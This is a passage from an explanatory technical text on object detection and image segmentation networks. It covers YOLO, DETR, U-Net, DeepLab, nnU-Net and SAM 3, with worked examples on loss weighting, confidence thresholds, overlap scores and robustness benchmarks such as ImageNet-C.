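The cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it. A dog centred at pixel (200, 300) belongs to the fourth column and the fifth row, because 200/64 = 3.1 and 300/64 = 4.7. Of the cell's two boxes, training assigns the dog to whichever currently overlaps it more, so the two gradually specialise in different sizes and shapes. The loss adds up squared errors with different weights:

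| Error | Which boxes or cells | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, and square roots of width and height | Responsible boxes | 5 |
| Confidence | Responsible boxes | 1 |
| Confidence, which should be zero | All other boxes | 0.5 |
| Class probabilities | Cells with an object | 1 |

Most cells contain no object, and with equal weights these cells would push every confidence towards zero. The square roots make the same error count more in a small box than in a large one. If a box should span 10% of the image's width and the network predicts 20%, the penalty is about six times as large as when the box should span 80% and the network predicts 90%.

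Redmon and colleagues compared the detectors on PASCAL VOC 2007, with the same training images for each.

| Detector | mAP | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fast YOLO (a smaller version) | 52.7% | 155 |
| YOLO | 63.4% | 45 |
| YOLO with a VGG backbone | 66.4% | 21 |
| Faster R-CNN with a VGG backbone | 73.2% | 7 |

YOLO was about six times as fast as Faster R-CNN, but about 10 points less accurate. It was especially weak on small objects. On the 2012 test set, its average precision was 22.7% for bottles, compared with 49.8% for Faster R-CNN, and 63.5% for people, compared with 79.6%. YOLO also predicted only one class per cell, so it struggled with groups of small objects such as flocks of birds.

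Redmon and colleagues compared YOLO's errors by type with those of Fast R-CNN, which has the same final stage as Faster R-CNN. Among Fast R-CNN's most confident detections, 13.6% were false alarms on background, almost three times YOLO's rate. The team attributes YOLO's lower rate to the context it gets from using the whole image for every prediction. However, badly placed boxes made up more than half of YOLO's errors.

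YOLO and Fast R-CNN worked well together because they made different mistakes. Using YOLO to rescore Fast R-CNN's boxes raised mAP from 71.8% to 75.0%, while combining different versions of Fast R-CNN gained at most 0.6 points. An engineer who adds a second detector as a backup should therefore check that its errors differ from those of the first.

YOLO's accuracy also fell less than R-CNN's on unfamiliar images. When Redmon and colleagues tested both on detecting people, YOLO's average precision fell from 59.2% on photographs to 53.3% on Picasso's paintings, while R-CNN's fell from 54.2% to 10.4%. They attributed R-CNN's drop partly to selective search being tuned for photographs.

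### Small objects and too much background

Small objects are hard for a convolutional network to detect because its most informative feature maps are also its coarsest. Late layers may have only one position for every 32 pixels in each direction, while the finer maps of the early layers show little more than edges and blobs of colour.

A feature pyramid, which researchers at Facebook and Cornell introduced in 2016, combines the two. It uses 1×1 convolutions to give the maps the same number of channels, then doubles the resolution of the coarsest map and adds the result to the next finer one. Repeating this produces maps at different resolutions that all contain information from the late layers. The detector looks for small objects on the fine maps and large ones on the coarse maps. Recent YOLO versions typically resize the image to 640×640 pixels and use maps of 80×80, 40×40 and 20×20 positions,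 for a total of 8,400, compared with 49 cells in the original YOLO.

Adding positions also adds background boxes. When Girshick trained a Fast R-CNN on about 45,000 evenly spread boxes per image instead of 2,000 proposals, mAP fell from about 59% to 53%. He suggested that an undiscovered technique might make dense boxes work as well as proposals. Faster R-CNN avoided the problem by training on a sample of 256 anchors per image, up to half of which matched objects.

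The focal loss, which appeared in 2017 with a one-stage detector called RetinaNet, allows a detector to train on every position. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, then

ordinary loss = −log p

focal loss = −(1 − p)² log p

The focal loss's extra factor is close to zero when the network already gives the correct class a probability near 1. Suppose an image has 20,000 background positions where the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and ten objects where it gives the correct class only 0.1. Under the ordinary loss, the background contributes 201 to the total and the objects contribute 23, so training mostly makes the network slightly more confident about empty road and sky. Under the focal loss, the background contributes 0.02 and the objects contribute 18.7.

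Many YOLO versions can still fail to learn from very small objects. During training, they match an object to the map positions whose centres lie inside its box. On the finest map those centres are 8 pixels apart, so a smaller object can fall between them, and the network learns nothing from it. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by enlarging the boxes of such objects for the matching step only. A user whose detector predates the fix could easily overlook the problem, since large objects dominate many test sets.

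### Removing duplicate boxes

A detector that predicts boxes at thousands of positions usually finds the same object several times. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. For each class, it keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box whose IoU with it is above a threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

Suppose a detector returns two "person" boxes of 100×100 pixels, one 20 pixels to the right of the other, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, non-maximum suppression deletes the lower-confidence box.

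That is correct if both boxes show the same person. But the second box may show another pedestrian, partly hidden behind the first, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only the coordinates and confidences. At this threshold, it keeps only one box for any two people of equal size whose boxes are offset sideways by less than a third of their width, so the system can lose a pedestrian whom the network detected correctly. A threshold of 0.7 would keep both boxes in the example, but it would also let through more duplicates.

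### YOLO's later versions

Different groups have used the name YOLO for their own designs, so a higher-numbered version is not always a successor by the same group. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, made YOLOv6, and Tsinghua University made YOLOv10. Ultralytics, a company that sells computer-vision software, made YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26. The main changes between versions concern anchors, attention and duplicate detections.

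The second and third versions of YOLO adopted anchors, as in Faster R-CNN. Anchors work best when their sizes and shapes suit the objects in the dataset, so someone has to choose them. YOLOv8 dropped anchors and predicts the distances from each map position to the four sides of the box. It expresses each distance as a set of probabilities over 16 steps, which limits a box to about 960 pixels across. In a 1280-pixel image, an object close to the camera can be wider than that. YOLO26 predicts the distances directly, so it doesn't have this limit.

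YOLO12 (2025) is built around attention, the operation that vision transformers use. Ultralytics lists it mainly for benchmarking and recommends YOLO26 or YOLO11 for stable production use.

YOLOv10 (2024) made non-maximum suppression unnecessary by training two sets of output layers on the same backbone. The first learns to detect each object from several positions, which gives it many training examples but produces duplicates. The second may use only one position per object, and a confident box from any other position counts as an error. It therefore learns to produce one box per object, and the first set can be switched off after training. YOLO26 uses the same method but gradually gives the second set more weight during training.

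Ultralytics released YOLO26 in five sizes in January 2026. Three are shown here with their accuracy on COCO and their time per image without non-maximum suppression.

| Size | mAP with suppression | mAP without | Time on an Nvidia T4 GPU | Time on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 40.9% | 40.1% | 1.7 ms | 39 ms |
| Medium | 53.1% | 52.5% | 4.7 ms | 220 ms |
| Largest | 57.5% | 56.9% | 11.8 ms | 526 ms |

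The abstract of the YOLO26 paper pairs a score of 57.5% with a time of 11.8 milliseconds, but that time belongs with the 56.9% score. At the launch, Ultralytics said that removing suppression did not reduce accuracy, although its own figures show a loss of 0.6 to 0.8 points. The June paper describes the output without suppression as the default, but by late November the software's documentation listed suppression as the default again, for the sake of accuracy. This one setting can change how the same trained network handles a crowd.

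YOLO27 is not out yet. In November 2026 Ultralytics described it as being in final development, with no set launch date.

### Transformer detectors

DETR (2020) also avoids suppression, but with a transformer. It starts from a fixed number of "queries", lists of numbers that the network learns during training. Attention updates each query using the whole image and the other queries, and the network then converts each query into either a box with a class or "no object". Training matches every true object to exactly one query, so a second box on the same object counts as an error. DETR uses no anchors or proposals, but its early versions were too slow for live video.

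Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) at Roboflow and Carnegie Mellon University developed RF-DETR, a faster descendant of DETR whose backbone is DINOv2, an extensively pre-trained vision transformer. They train one network while randomly varying its image resolution, patch size and number of layers, then pick the combination with the best accuracy for the speed they need. The largest version was the first real-time detector to exceed 60% mAP on COCO.

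The medium version scores 54.7% in 4.4 milliseconds on a T4, compared with 52.5% in 4.7 milliseconds for the medium YOLO26. But the figures come from different laboratories, and timings are hard to compare. Robinson and colleagues found that GPUs slow down as they heat up, and that published YOLO timings often leave out suppression. Jocher and colleagues report that YOLO26 equals or beats other real-time detectors, and argue that its standard convolutions run on more kinds of chip. Both companies have an interest in the result, so a buyer would do well to time the candidates on the intended hardware.

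Accuracy can also change when engineers prepare a network for that hardware. They often convert it from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers to make it faster. When Robinson and colleagues did this to D-FINE, another transformer detector, its mAP fell from 55.1% to 0.5%. Changing a setting in the conversion code restored it to 55.0%. YOLO11's medium version, with a published score of 51.5%, reached only 48.3% after conversion. Engineers therefore can't rely on a published score for a converted network until they have tested that network in the form in which it will run.

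Robinson and colleagues also argue that recent detectors are too specialised for COCO, with training settings that suit its size and its number of objects per image. Some common settings are wrong for other uses. Flipping training images upside down can improve benchmark results, but it could cause a car's detector to report reflections in puddles as people.

### Misses and false alarms

All these detectors give each box a confidence, and someone has to choose the minimum confidence at which the system acts on a box. In the earlier example of three cars and four boxes, the boxes have confidences of 0.9 (right), 0.8 (wrong), 0.7 (right) and 0.6 (wrong).

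| Threshold | Cars found | Cars missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.65 detects another car but also adds a false alarm. Lowering it further only adds another false alarm, and the detector misses the third car at every threshold.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If a box has a probability p of being a real object, reporting it makes sense when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The threshold should therefore be

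cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a pedestrian is 19 times as bad as braking for nothing, the formula gives a threshold of 1/20, or 0.05. False alarms from a weapon detector that summons armed police do much more harm, so it needs a higher threshold. The formula assumes that boxes with a confidence of 0.05 are real 5% of the time, which an engineer has to check on images from where the detector will be used. In the original YOLO, the confidence isn't meant to be a probability, since it also reflects how well the box fits.

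mAP does not settle the matter, because it combines all thresholds. Robinson and colleagues describe 0.01 as the standard cut-off for benchmarking detectors that use suppression, while the online demo of YOLO26 starts at 0.25. A pedestrian whom the network detects with a confidence of 0.1 can add to the benchmark score, but the demo would not show her. Two detectors with the same mAP can also miss very different numbers of people at the threshold that a car maker chooses. A safety engineer would want the miss rate at that threshold, broken down by distance and by how much of the person is visible.

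Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. A false alarm is a box that someone can look at and reject. If the detector misses a pedestrian, whether because of fog, a printed patch that lowers its confidence, or suppression in a crowd, its output is the same as if she were not there. This also applies to objects outside the detector's classes. COCO has no class for a wheelchair or a fallen tree, so training on it treats both as background.

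A company that reviews only its detector's boxes can estimate precision but not recall. To count the objects the detector missed, the company has to pay people to label images in which the detector found nothing, or compare the output with another source, such as radar or the video frames just before and after.

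## Segmentation networks: U-Net and DeepLab

Unlike a classifier, a segmentation network labels every pixel, so it needs both context and precise position. To decide whether a grey pixel belongs to a road or a lorry, it needs context from a large area around that pixel. Strides and pooling provide this context but discard precise position. The last feature map of VGG or ResNet has only one position for each 32×32 block of pixels, which is too coarse to show exactly where the lorry ends.

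### From classifier to segmenter

Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, turned existing classifiers into segmenters by treating their fully connected layers as convolutions. VGG's first fully connected layer takes in a map of 7×7 positions and has 4,096 outputs. A convolution with 4,096 filters, each covering 7×7 positions, does the same calculation, and it also works on a larger map because the filters can slide across it. The converted network accepts an image of any size and returns a coarse grid of class scores.

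This is also faster than classifying many crops. AlexNet takes 1.2 milliseconds for one crop, so 100 crops would take 120 milliseconds. The converted network produces a 10×10 grid of scores from a 500×500 image in 22 milliseconds.

Long and colleagues enlarged the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, which gave rough, blob-like outlines. To sharpen them, they added skip connections from earlier layers. A 1×1 convolution computes class scores from a finer map, with one position per 16 pixels. The network then doubles the resolution of the coarse scores and adds them to the finer ones. This raised mIoU from 59.4% to 62.4% on PASCAL VOC validation images (labelled images held back to compare designs). Another skip connection, from a map with one position per 8 pixels, added only 0.3 points. Using the 16-pixel map alone worked poorly because it captures too little context.

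On the VOC 2012 test set, the network scored 62.2%, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier system, and took about 0.2 seconds per image instead of 50. Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) raised the score to 67.2% in a longer paper with the same title.

### U-Net

Biologists and doctors often have only a few dozen labelled images. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed U-Net for this situation. It has a contracting path that shrinks the feature map, an expanding path that enlarges it, and skip connections between the two at every resolution.

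Each level of the contracting path applies two 3×3 convolutions without padding, then halves the width of the map by pooling. The next level has twice as many channels. Each level of the expanding path doubles the width of the map and halves the number of channels. It then attaches the map from the same level of the contracting path as extra channels and applies two more 3×3 convolutions. A final 1×1 convolution gives the class scores. The table shows the width of the map at each step, down the contracting path and then up the expanding path.

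| Level | Channels | Contracting path | Expanding path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 572 → 570 → 568 | 392 → 390 → 388 |
| 2 | 128 | 284 → 282 → 280 | 200 → 198 → 196 |
| 3 | 256 | 140 → 138 → 136 | 104 → 102 → 100 |
| 4 | 512 | 68 → 66 → 64 | 56 → 54 → 52 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 → 30 → 28 | |

The output is smaller than the input because each unpadded 3×3 convolution removes one position from every side. On level 1 a pair of convolutions costs 4 pixels of width. On level 5 each position stands for 16 pixels, so a pair costs 64. The total is

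4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 = 184

and 572 − 184 = 388. The maps from the contracting path are also too large for the expanding path, so the network crops them first, from 568 to 392 on level 1.

Padding would avoid the shrinkage, but pixels near the border would then get part of their context from added zeros. Without padding, U-Net can segment a large microscope image in tiles that fit together without seams. Each 388×388-pixel tile needs a 92-pixel margin on every side, taken from the neighbouring parts of the image. At the edge of the whole image, U-Net fills the margin by mirroring the image.

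Touching cells are another difficulty. If the network labels the thin gap between two cells as "cell", they merge into one, although only a few pixels are wrong. Ronneberger and colleagues therefore gave those pixels more weight in the loss:

w = w_c + 10 × exp(−(d₁ + d₂)² / (2 × 5²))

Here w_c compensates for classes with few pixels, and d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest cells. A background pixel 2 pixels from both cells gets an extra weight of 10 × e^(−0.32) = 7.3. At 10 pixels from both, the extra weight is 0.003.

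One of U-Net's training sets had just 30 images, electron microscope pictures of a fruit fly larva's nerve cord, so the team added randomly distorted copies. For each copy, a program draws random shifts, typically about 10 pixels, on a coarse 3×3 grid and interpolates between them, so that the picture bends smoothly. Real tissue varies in much the same way, so the distorted images are realistic. Each original image also has 262,144 labelled pixels, which provide more training data than the number of images suggests, though neighbouring pixels are too alike to count as separate examples.

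In the challenge that supplied these images, U-Net had the lowest warping error, which penalises wrongly split or merged cells. It scored 0.000353, against 0.000420 for an earlier convolutional network that classified one pixel at a time. Human annotators did far better, at 0.000005. On a different measure, U-Net scored worse than programs with processing steps made specially for this dataset. It won more clearly in a 2015 cell-tracking challenge, with an IoU of 92% against 83% for the runner-up on one set of cells, and 77.5% against 46% on another. Ronneberger and colleagues did not test the skips, loss weights and distortions separately, so these results do not show how much each contributed.

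### DeepLab and dilated convolution

U-Net shrinks the map and then restores it, whereas DeepLab, a series of four designs from researchers at Google and several universities, avoids some of the shrinking. *Semantic Image Segmentation with Deep Convolutional Nets and Fully Connected CRFs* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2014) describes the original version, which removes the strides from VGG's last two pooling layers, leaving one position for every 8 pixels instead of 32.

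With positions closer together, the later filters would cover a smaller part of the image. Dilated convolution (or "atrous", from the French for "with holes") compensates by spacing out the filter's weights. For one row of a filter with weights a, b and c:

```
rate 1    a b c
rate 2    a . b . c
rate 3    a . . b . . c
```

A filter k weights wide has k − 1 gaps, and a dilation rate of r adds r − 1 positions to each gap. Its effective width is therefore

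k + (k − 1)(r − 1)

while the number of weights stays the same. Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2016), in *DeepLab*, compared several filters for the layer that had been VGG's first fully connected one. The scores are for VOC 2012 validation images.

| Filter | Rate | Effective width | Weights in the network | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 4 | 7 + 6 × 3 = 25 | 134 million | 67.6% |
| 4×4 | 4 | 4 + 3 × 3 = 13 | 65 million | 63.7% |
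| 4×4 | 8 | 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 | 65 million | 67.1% |
| 3×3 | 12 | 3 + 2 × 11 = 25 | 20.5 million | 67.6% |

The three filters with an effective width of 25 scored about the same, and the narrower one scored over 3 points lower. The 3×3 version matched the 7×7 version's score and had less than a sixth of the weights, partly because it also had fewer channels.

The second version of DeepLab handles objects of different sizes by applying 3×3 filters side by side at rates of 6, 12, 18 and 24, which makes them 13 to 49 positions wide. With a VGG backbone, this raised mIoU from 65.8% to 69.0%.

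*Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2017) explains why very large rates stop working. If the rate is close to the width of the feature map, the outer weights nearly always fall on the padding and only the centre weight has any effect. The third version of DeepLab therefore drops the rate of 24 and adds the average of the whole map as an extra input. Padding also explains why reducing the size of the training images from 513 pixels to 321 lowered mIoU from 76.0% to 67.2%.

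The same paper measured how much shrinking the map hurts segmentation. When Chen and colleagues added extra blocks to a ResNet-50 and let them keep shrinking the map, down to one position per 256 pixels, the mIoU was 20.3%. It was 75.2% when they used dilation to keep one position per 8 pixels.

The first two versions also cleaned up the outlines with a conditional random field (CRF), a separate program that runs after the network. It looks for the labelling with the lowest total cost:

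cost = sum over pixels of −log P(label) + sum over pairs of pixels of a penalty if their labels differ

P is the network's probability for the label. The penalty is largest for pixels that are close together and similar in colour, so a boundary usually incurs the lowest penalty along a visible edge. The CRF added 3 to 5 points with a VGG backbone but only 1.3 with the best ResNet-101 version, whose outlines were already better. It also took half a second per image, several times as long as the network. The third version of DeepLab dropped the CRF and still scored higher than the earlier versions.

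DeepLab v3+ sharpens outlines inside the network instead. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Encoder-Decoder with Atrous Separable Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, added a small decoder that works like a single level of U-Net's expanding path. It enlarges the final map by a factor of four, attaches an early feature map with one position per 4 pixels, and applies two 3×3 convolutions. With a ResNet-101 backbone, mIoU rose from 77.2% to 78.9% overall, and by 4.8 points in a narrow band along object edges. Adding another skip connection, as in U-Net, brought no significant improvement.

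| Version | Main changes | mIoU, VOC 2012 test set |
|---|---|---|
| v1 (2014) | Dilated convolution and CRF, VGG backbone | 71.6% |
| v2 (2016) | Several dilation rates, ResNet-101 backbone | 79.7% |
| v3 (2017) | Whole-image average, no CRF | 85.7% |
| v3+ (2018) | Decoder, Xception backbone | 87.8% |

The improvements in this table overstate the effect of the designs, because the backbone and the training changed too. From v2 onwards, the networks were also trained on COCO, which alone raised v3's validation score from 79.8% to 82.7%. Pre-training on another 300 million images raised v3+'s test score to 89.0%. All these scores are for clean photographs, and *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) found that v3 performs poorly on images with noise, blur or fog.

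### nnU-Net and fair comparison

After 2015, researchers published many modified U-Nets, each with better scores than the original. *nnU-Net* (Isensee, Petersen and colleagues, 2018), short for "no new net", left the design almost unchanged and automated the choices around it.

*Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) describes a program that measures properties of the dataset and uses them to set up the image preparation, network and training. The program then trains up to three U-Nets. One works on 2D slices, another works on the full 3D scan, and the third pairs a coarse 3D network with another that refines its output. To choose between them, the program splits the training data into five parts and tests each network on the part it did not train on. It keeps the best network or a combination of networks.

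The Medical Segmentation Decathlon tested such programs on ten tasks and did not allow manual adjustment between them. When Isensee and colleagues submitted their paper, nnU-Net had the highest average Dice score for every class but one in the seven tasks of the first phase.

New designs kept appearing, many of them based on transformers or on Mamba, a newer kind of layer for processing long sequences. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, retrained 19 networks on the same six datasets, with the same limit on GPU memory. Some of their Dice scores, in percent:

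| Network | Type | Kidneys and tumours | Abdominal organs | Heart | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, original | Convolutional | 86.0 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 9 h |
| nnU-Net, large, with ResNet shortcuts | Convolutional | 88.2 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 35 h |
| MedNeXt | Convolutional | 88.3 | 89.6 | 92.7 | 68 h |
| U-Mamba | Mamba | 86.2 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 24 h |
| U-Mamba without its Mamba layers | Convolutional | 86.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 24 h |
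| SwinUNETR V2 | Transformer | 84.1 | 86.2 | 92.0 | 15 h |
| nnFormer | Transformer | 75.9 | 81.6 | 92.4 | 8 h |

U-Mamba performed equally well with and without its Mamba layers. Its published advantage came from ResNet-style shortcuts, which the U-Net in the original comparison lacked. In other papers, the proposed network had more training data or a larger GPU than its rivals, or was compared with a badly configured U-Net.

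The choice of dataset can also make a network appear better than others when it isn't. Papers that claimed an improvement used a median of three datasets. On BTCV, a popular set of 30 abdominal scans, scores varied more between splits of the data than between networks.

Isensee and colleagues developed nnU-Net and ran 16 of the 19 networks inside its software, which may favour designs like their own. Their claim that transformers failed to match the original nnU-Net is too broad, since two transformers beat it on the heart scans. They trained nearly all the networks from scratch on small datasets, which suits convolution, and they accept that transformers may do better with more data and pre-training.

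### Promptable models

Meta's Segment Anything Models (SAM) brought very large-scale pre-training to segmentation. In the 2023 version, a user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model outlines it. SAM 2 extended this to video. SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) also accepts a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", or a box around one example, and outlines every matching object.

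SAM 3 is a transformer with a detector based on DETR. To score an outline, it multiplies the probability that the requested thing is anywhere in the image by the probability that the outline matches it, given that the thing is there. Its training data include 52 million outlines that people or AI models checked and 1.4 billion that software produced without human help. Many of the phrases in the training data name things that are absent from the image. When trained without such examples, the model was much worse at recognising that the requested thing was absent.

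SAM 3 scored 54.1 on its developers' own benchmark of unusual phrases, compared with 72.8 for people and 24.6 for the best earlier model. It has the advantage of needing no training for a new class, but a network trained on a fixed set of classes can still do better on those classes. SAM 3 reached an mIoU of 65.2% on the Cityscapes validation images without training on that dataset, while DeepLab v3+ had reached 79.6% in 2018 after training on it.

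The gap can be much wider in medicine. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAM3*, gave SAM 3 only a phrase and compared it with networks trained for each task. On CT scans of livers and liver tumours, its Dice score was 0.14, against 0.77 for nnU-Net. Asked for "liver", it often outlined the lungs. For cell nuclei in one set of tissue images it scored 0 with the word "nuclei" and 0.68 with "cell". They then fine-tuned SAM 3 on medical images and tried adding a box to the phrase:

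| Network | Breast tumours | Bowel polyps |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, trained on the dataset | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| SAM 3, phrase only | 0 | 0 |
| SAM 3, phrase and box | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned SAM 3, phrase only | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned SAM 3, phrase and box | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The fine-tuned model beat U-Net only when it was given a box, and the boxes came from the correct answers. They gave the model the tumour's location, which U-Net had to find. The result is relevant to a doctor who has already spotted a tumour and wants to measure it, but not to a program that has to search for tumours. The version of SAM may matter less when a box is provided. In sample images from eight parts of the body, *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) found SAM 2 and SAM 3 similar in most cases, with SAM 3 better in some difficult ones.

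Adapted models that need no prompt have come closer to nnU-Net in 2026, but the comparisons have weaknesses. *Spectral Adapters for Segment Anything Model-based Segmentation of Colorectal Liver Metastases* (2026) reports a Dice score of 0.76 for tumours, against 0.758 for nnU-Net. However, it tested the adapted SAM only on slices that contain a tumour and nnU-Net on whole scans, which allow many more false alarms. *Dual-Adaptive SAM3* (2026) reports better results than nnU-Net on four datasets, but its nnU-Net baseline scored only 72.7% on BTCV, compared with 83.1% for the original nnU-Net in *nnU-Net Revisited*. These two papers may have scored different organs or used different splits, but a ten-point difference in the baseline needs an explanation before anyone relies on the ranking. Researchers still use nnU-Net as the standard baseline, as in *Spatial Normalization for Cross-Domain Retinal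 Layer Segmentation in Optical Coherence Tomography* (2026).

### Small structures and overlap scores

Even in a fair comparison, Dice and IoU can favour the more dangerous network. Suppose a liver scan shows a tumour of 10,000 voxels (3D pixels) and another of 100. If a voxel is 1 mm wide, the tumours are about 27 mm and 6 mm across. Two networks segment the scan:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
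| Large tumour, voxels found | 9,500 | 9,300 |
| Small tumour, voxels found | 0 | 80 |
| Healthy voxels marked as tumour | 500 | 700 |
| Dice score | 0.945 | 0.930 |
| Tumours found | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Network A's Dice score is 2 × 9,500 / (2 × 9,500 + 500 + 600) = 0.945. If it had also found every voxel of the small tumour, it would have scored 0.950. Missing that tumour therefore lowers its score by 0.005, less than network B loses by outlining the large tumour slightly less accurately. A surgeon who relied on network A could remove the large tumour and leave the small one behind.

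Thin objects can also lose most of their shape without much effect on the score. Long and colleagues tested this on VOC images by shrinking the correct labels and enlarging them again, much as the Cityscapes team later did. Labels made of blocks 8 pixels wide still had an mIoU of 96.4%. With blocks 32 pixels wide, the mIoU was 86.1%, about what DeepLab v3 scored on similar photographs, although a lamp post or a bicycle wheel would be hard to recognise in blocks that large.

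Other measurements can reveal these errors. An evaluator can count how many tumours the network found in each size range and how many false ones it marked per scan. Scoring only the pixels near an edge helps to show errors in outlines. The gain from DeepLab's decoder was about three times as large on those pixels as in the overall mIoU. Evaluators also have to decide how to score a healthy scan on which the network correctly marks nothing, because the Dice formula then gives 0/0. If they leave out healthy scans, false alarms in healthy patients may not count at all.

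## Experiments on altered images

Researchers can find out how well a network will work in fog or with a dirty lens by altering the test photographs and measuring how much accuracy falls. The altered pictures keep their old labels, so nobody has to label them again. If only one thing has changed, any extra errors must come from that change.

### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a dataset made by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity.

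| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The benchmark's rules discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles changes that were not in its training data. Earlier research had found that training on one type of blur was not enough to protect a network against other types.

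Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet. For each corruption,

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities)

and the mean corruption error (mCE) averages this over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. A network can get a good mCE just by being more accurate in general, so a second score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error at every severity.

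Suppose AlexNet has an average error of 80% in fog and a ResNet-50 has 62%. The ResNet's corruption error is 62/80, or 78%. On clean images, AlexNet's error is 43.5% and the ResNet's is 23.9%, so fog adds 36.5 points to AlexNet's error and 38.1 to the ResNet's. The ResNet's relative corruption error is therefore 38.1/36.5, or 104%, which means that fog raises its error slightly more than AlexNet's, even though its error in fog is lower.

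The real results for 2019 were similar. DenseNet and ResNeXt, in the table below, are two descendants of ResNet.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, nearly all the improvement on corrupted images came from better overall accuracy. Later and larger networks also reduced the damage from corruption itself. DenseNet-121 was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but had a lower mean corruption error (mCE), so a buyer who looked only at clean accuracy would have picked the network that was worse on corrupted images.

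Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested much smaller changes, using short sequences in which each frame differs slightly from the one before. When the size of the picture changed gradually, a ResNet-18 had a 15.6% chance of changing its answer from one frame to the next. (One cause of this sensitivity is aliasing, which occurs when strides sample a feature map too coarsely.)

### LAION-C and models trained on web images

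ImageNet-C tested networks on unfamiliar images when they were trained on ImageNet alone. Many newer models are trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, including many that are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. A high score on ImageNet-C may now show only that the model has seen such images before.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that are rare even on the web. The distortions rebuild the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, shift strips of it sideways, redraw it in short vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes or small stickers, or change the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five levels, and the model chooses among 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat", so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Nineteen students took the same test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look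 at each picture.

| Model or person | Accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9% |
| EfficientNet-B3, trained on ImageNet | 33.2% |
| Average person | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Largest ConvNeXt, pre-trained on web images | 54.8% |
| Best person | 55.2% |
| EVA-G, a large vision transformer | 67.5% |

The ResNet-50 in this table has a clean ImageNet accuracy of 81.2%, so it was trained with a modern recipe. The ConvNeXt shows that a convolutional network can reach human level on this test, but it differs from the ResNet in size, design and training data, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the best score today is probably higher.

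EVA-G's lead over people depended on how the images were altered. When geometric shapes obscured the object, it was 81.0% accurate, compared with 34.3% for the average person, but on the pictures with shifted strips the two were almost equal. The models also made different mistakes from people. At the highest level, the stickers hid about 92% of the object, yet some models still named it. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to clues visible in the background, which would not help if the object appeared in an unusual place.

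### Texture or shape

In ordinary photographs, a cat's shape and its fur appear together. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks use shape or texture, with 1,280 images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Style transfer produced these images by repainting one picture with the surface patterns of another. People and networks then chose among 16 classes for each image.

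When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another result also suggests that networks can do well on ImageNet by using small details. A modified ResNet-50 with a receptive field of only 9×9 pixels, too small to cover the outline of most objects, still had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0%.

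Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the textures in ImageNet with those of randomly chosen paintings. A ResNet-50 trained on the altered images chose the shape 81% of the time. Training on the altered and original images together reduced the mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 points. The researchers concluded that the preference for texture came from the training images, and that relying on shape makes a network more robust.

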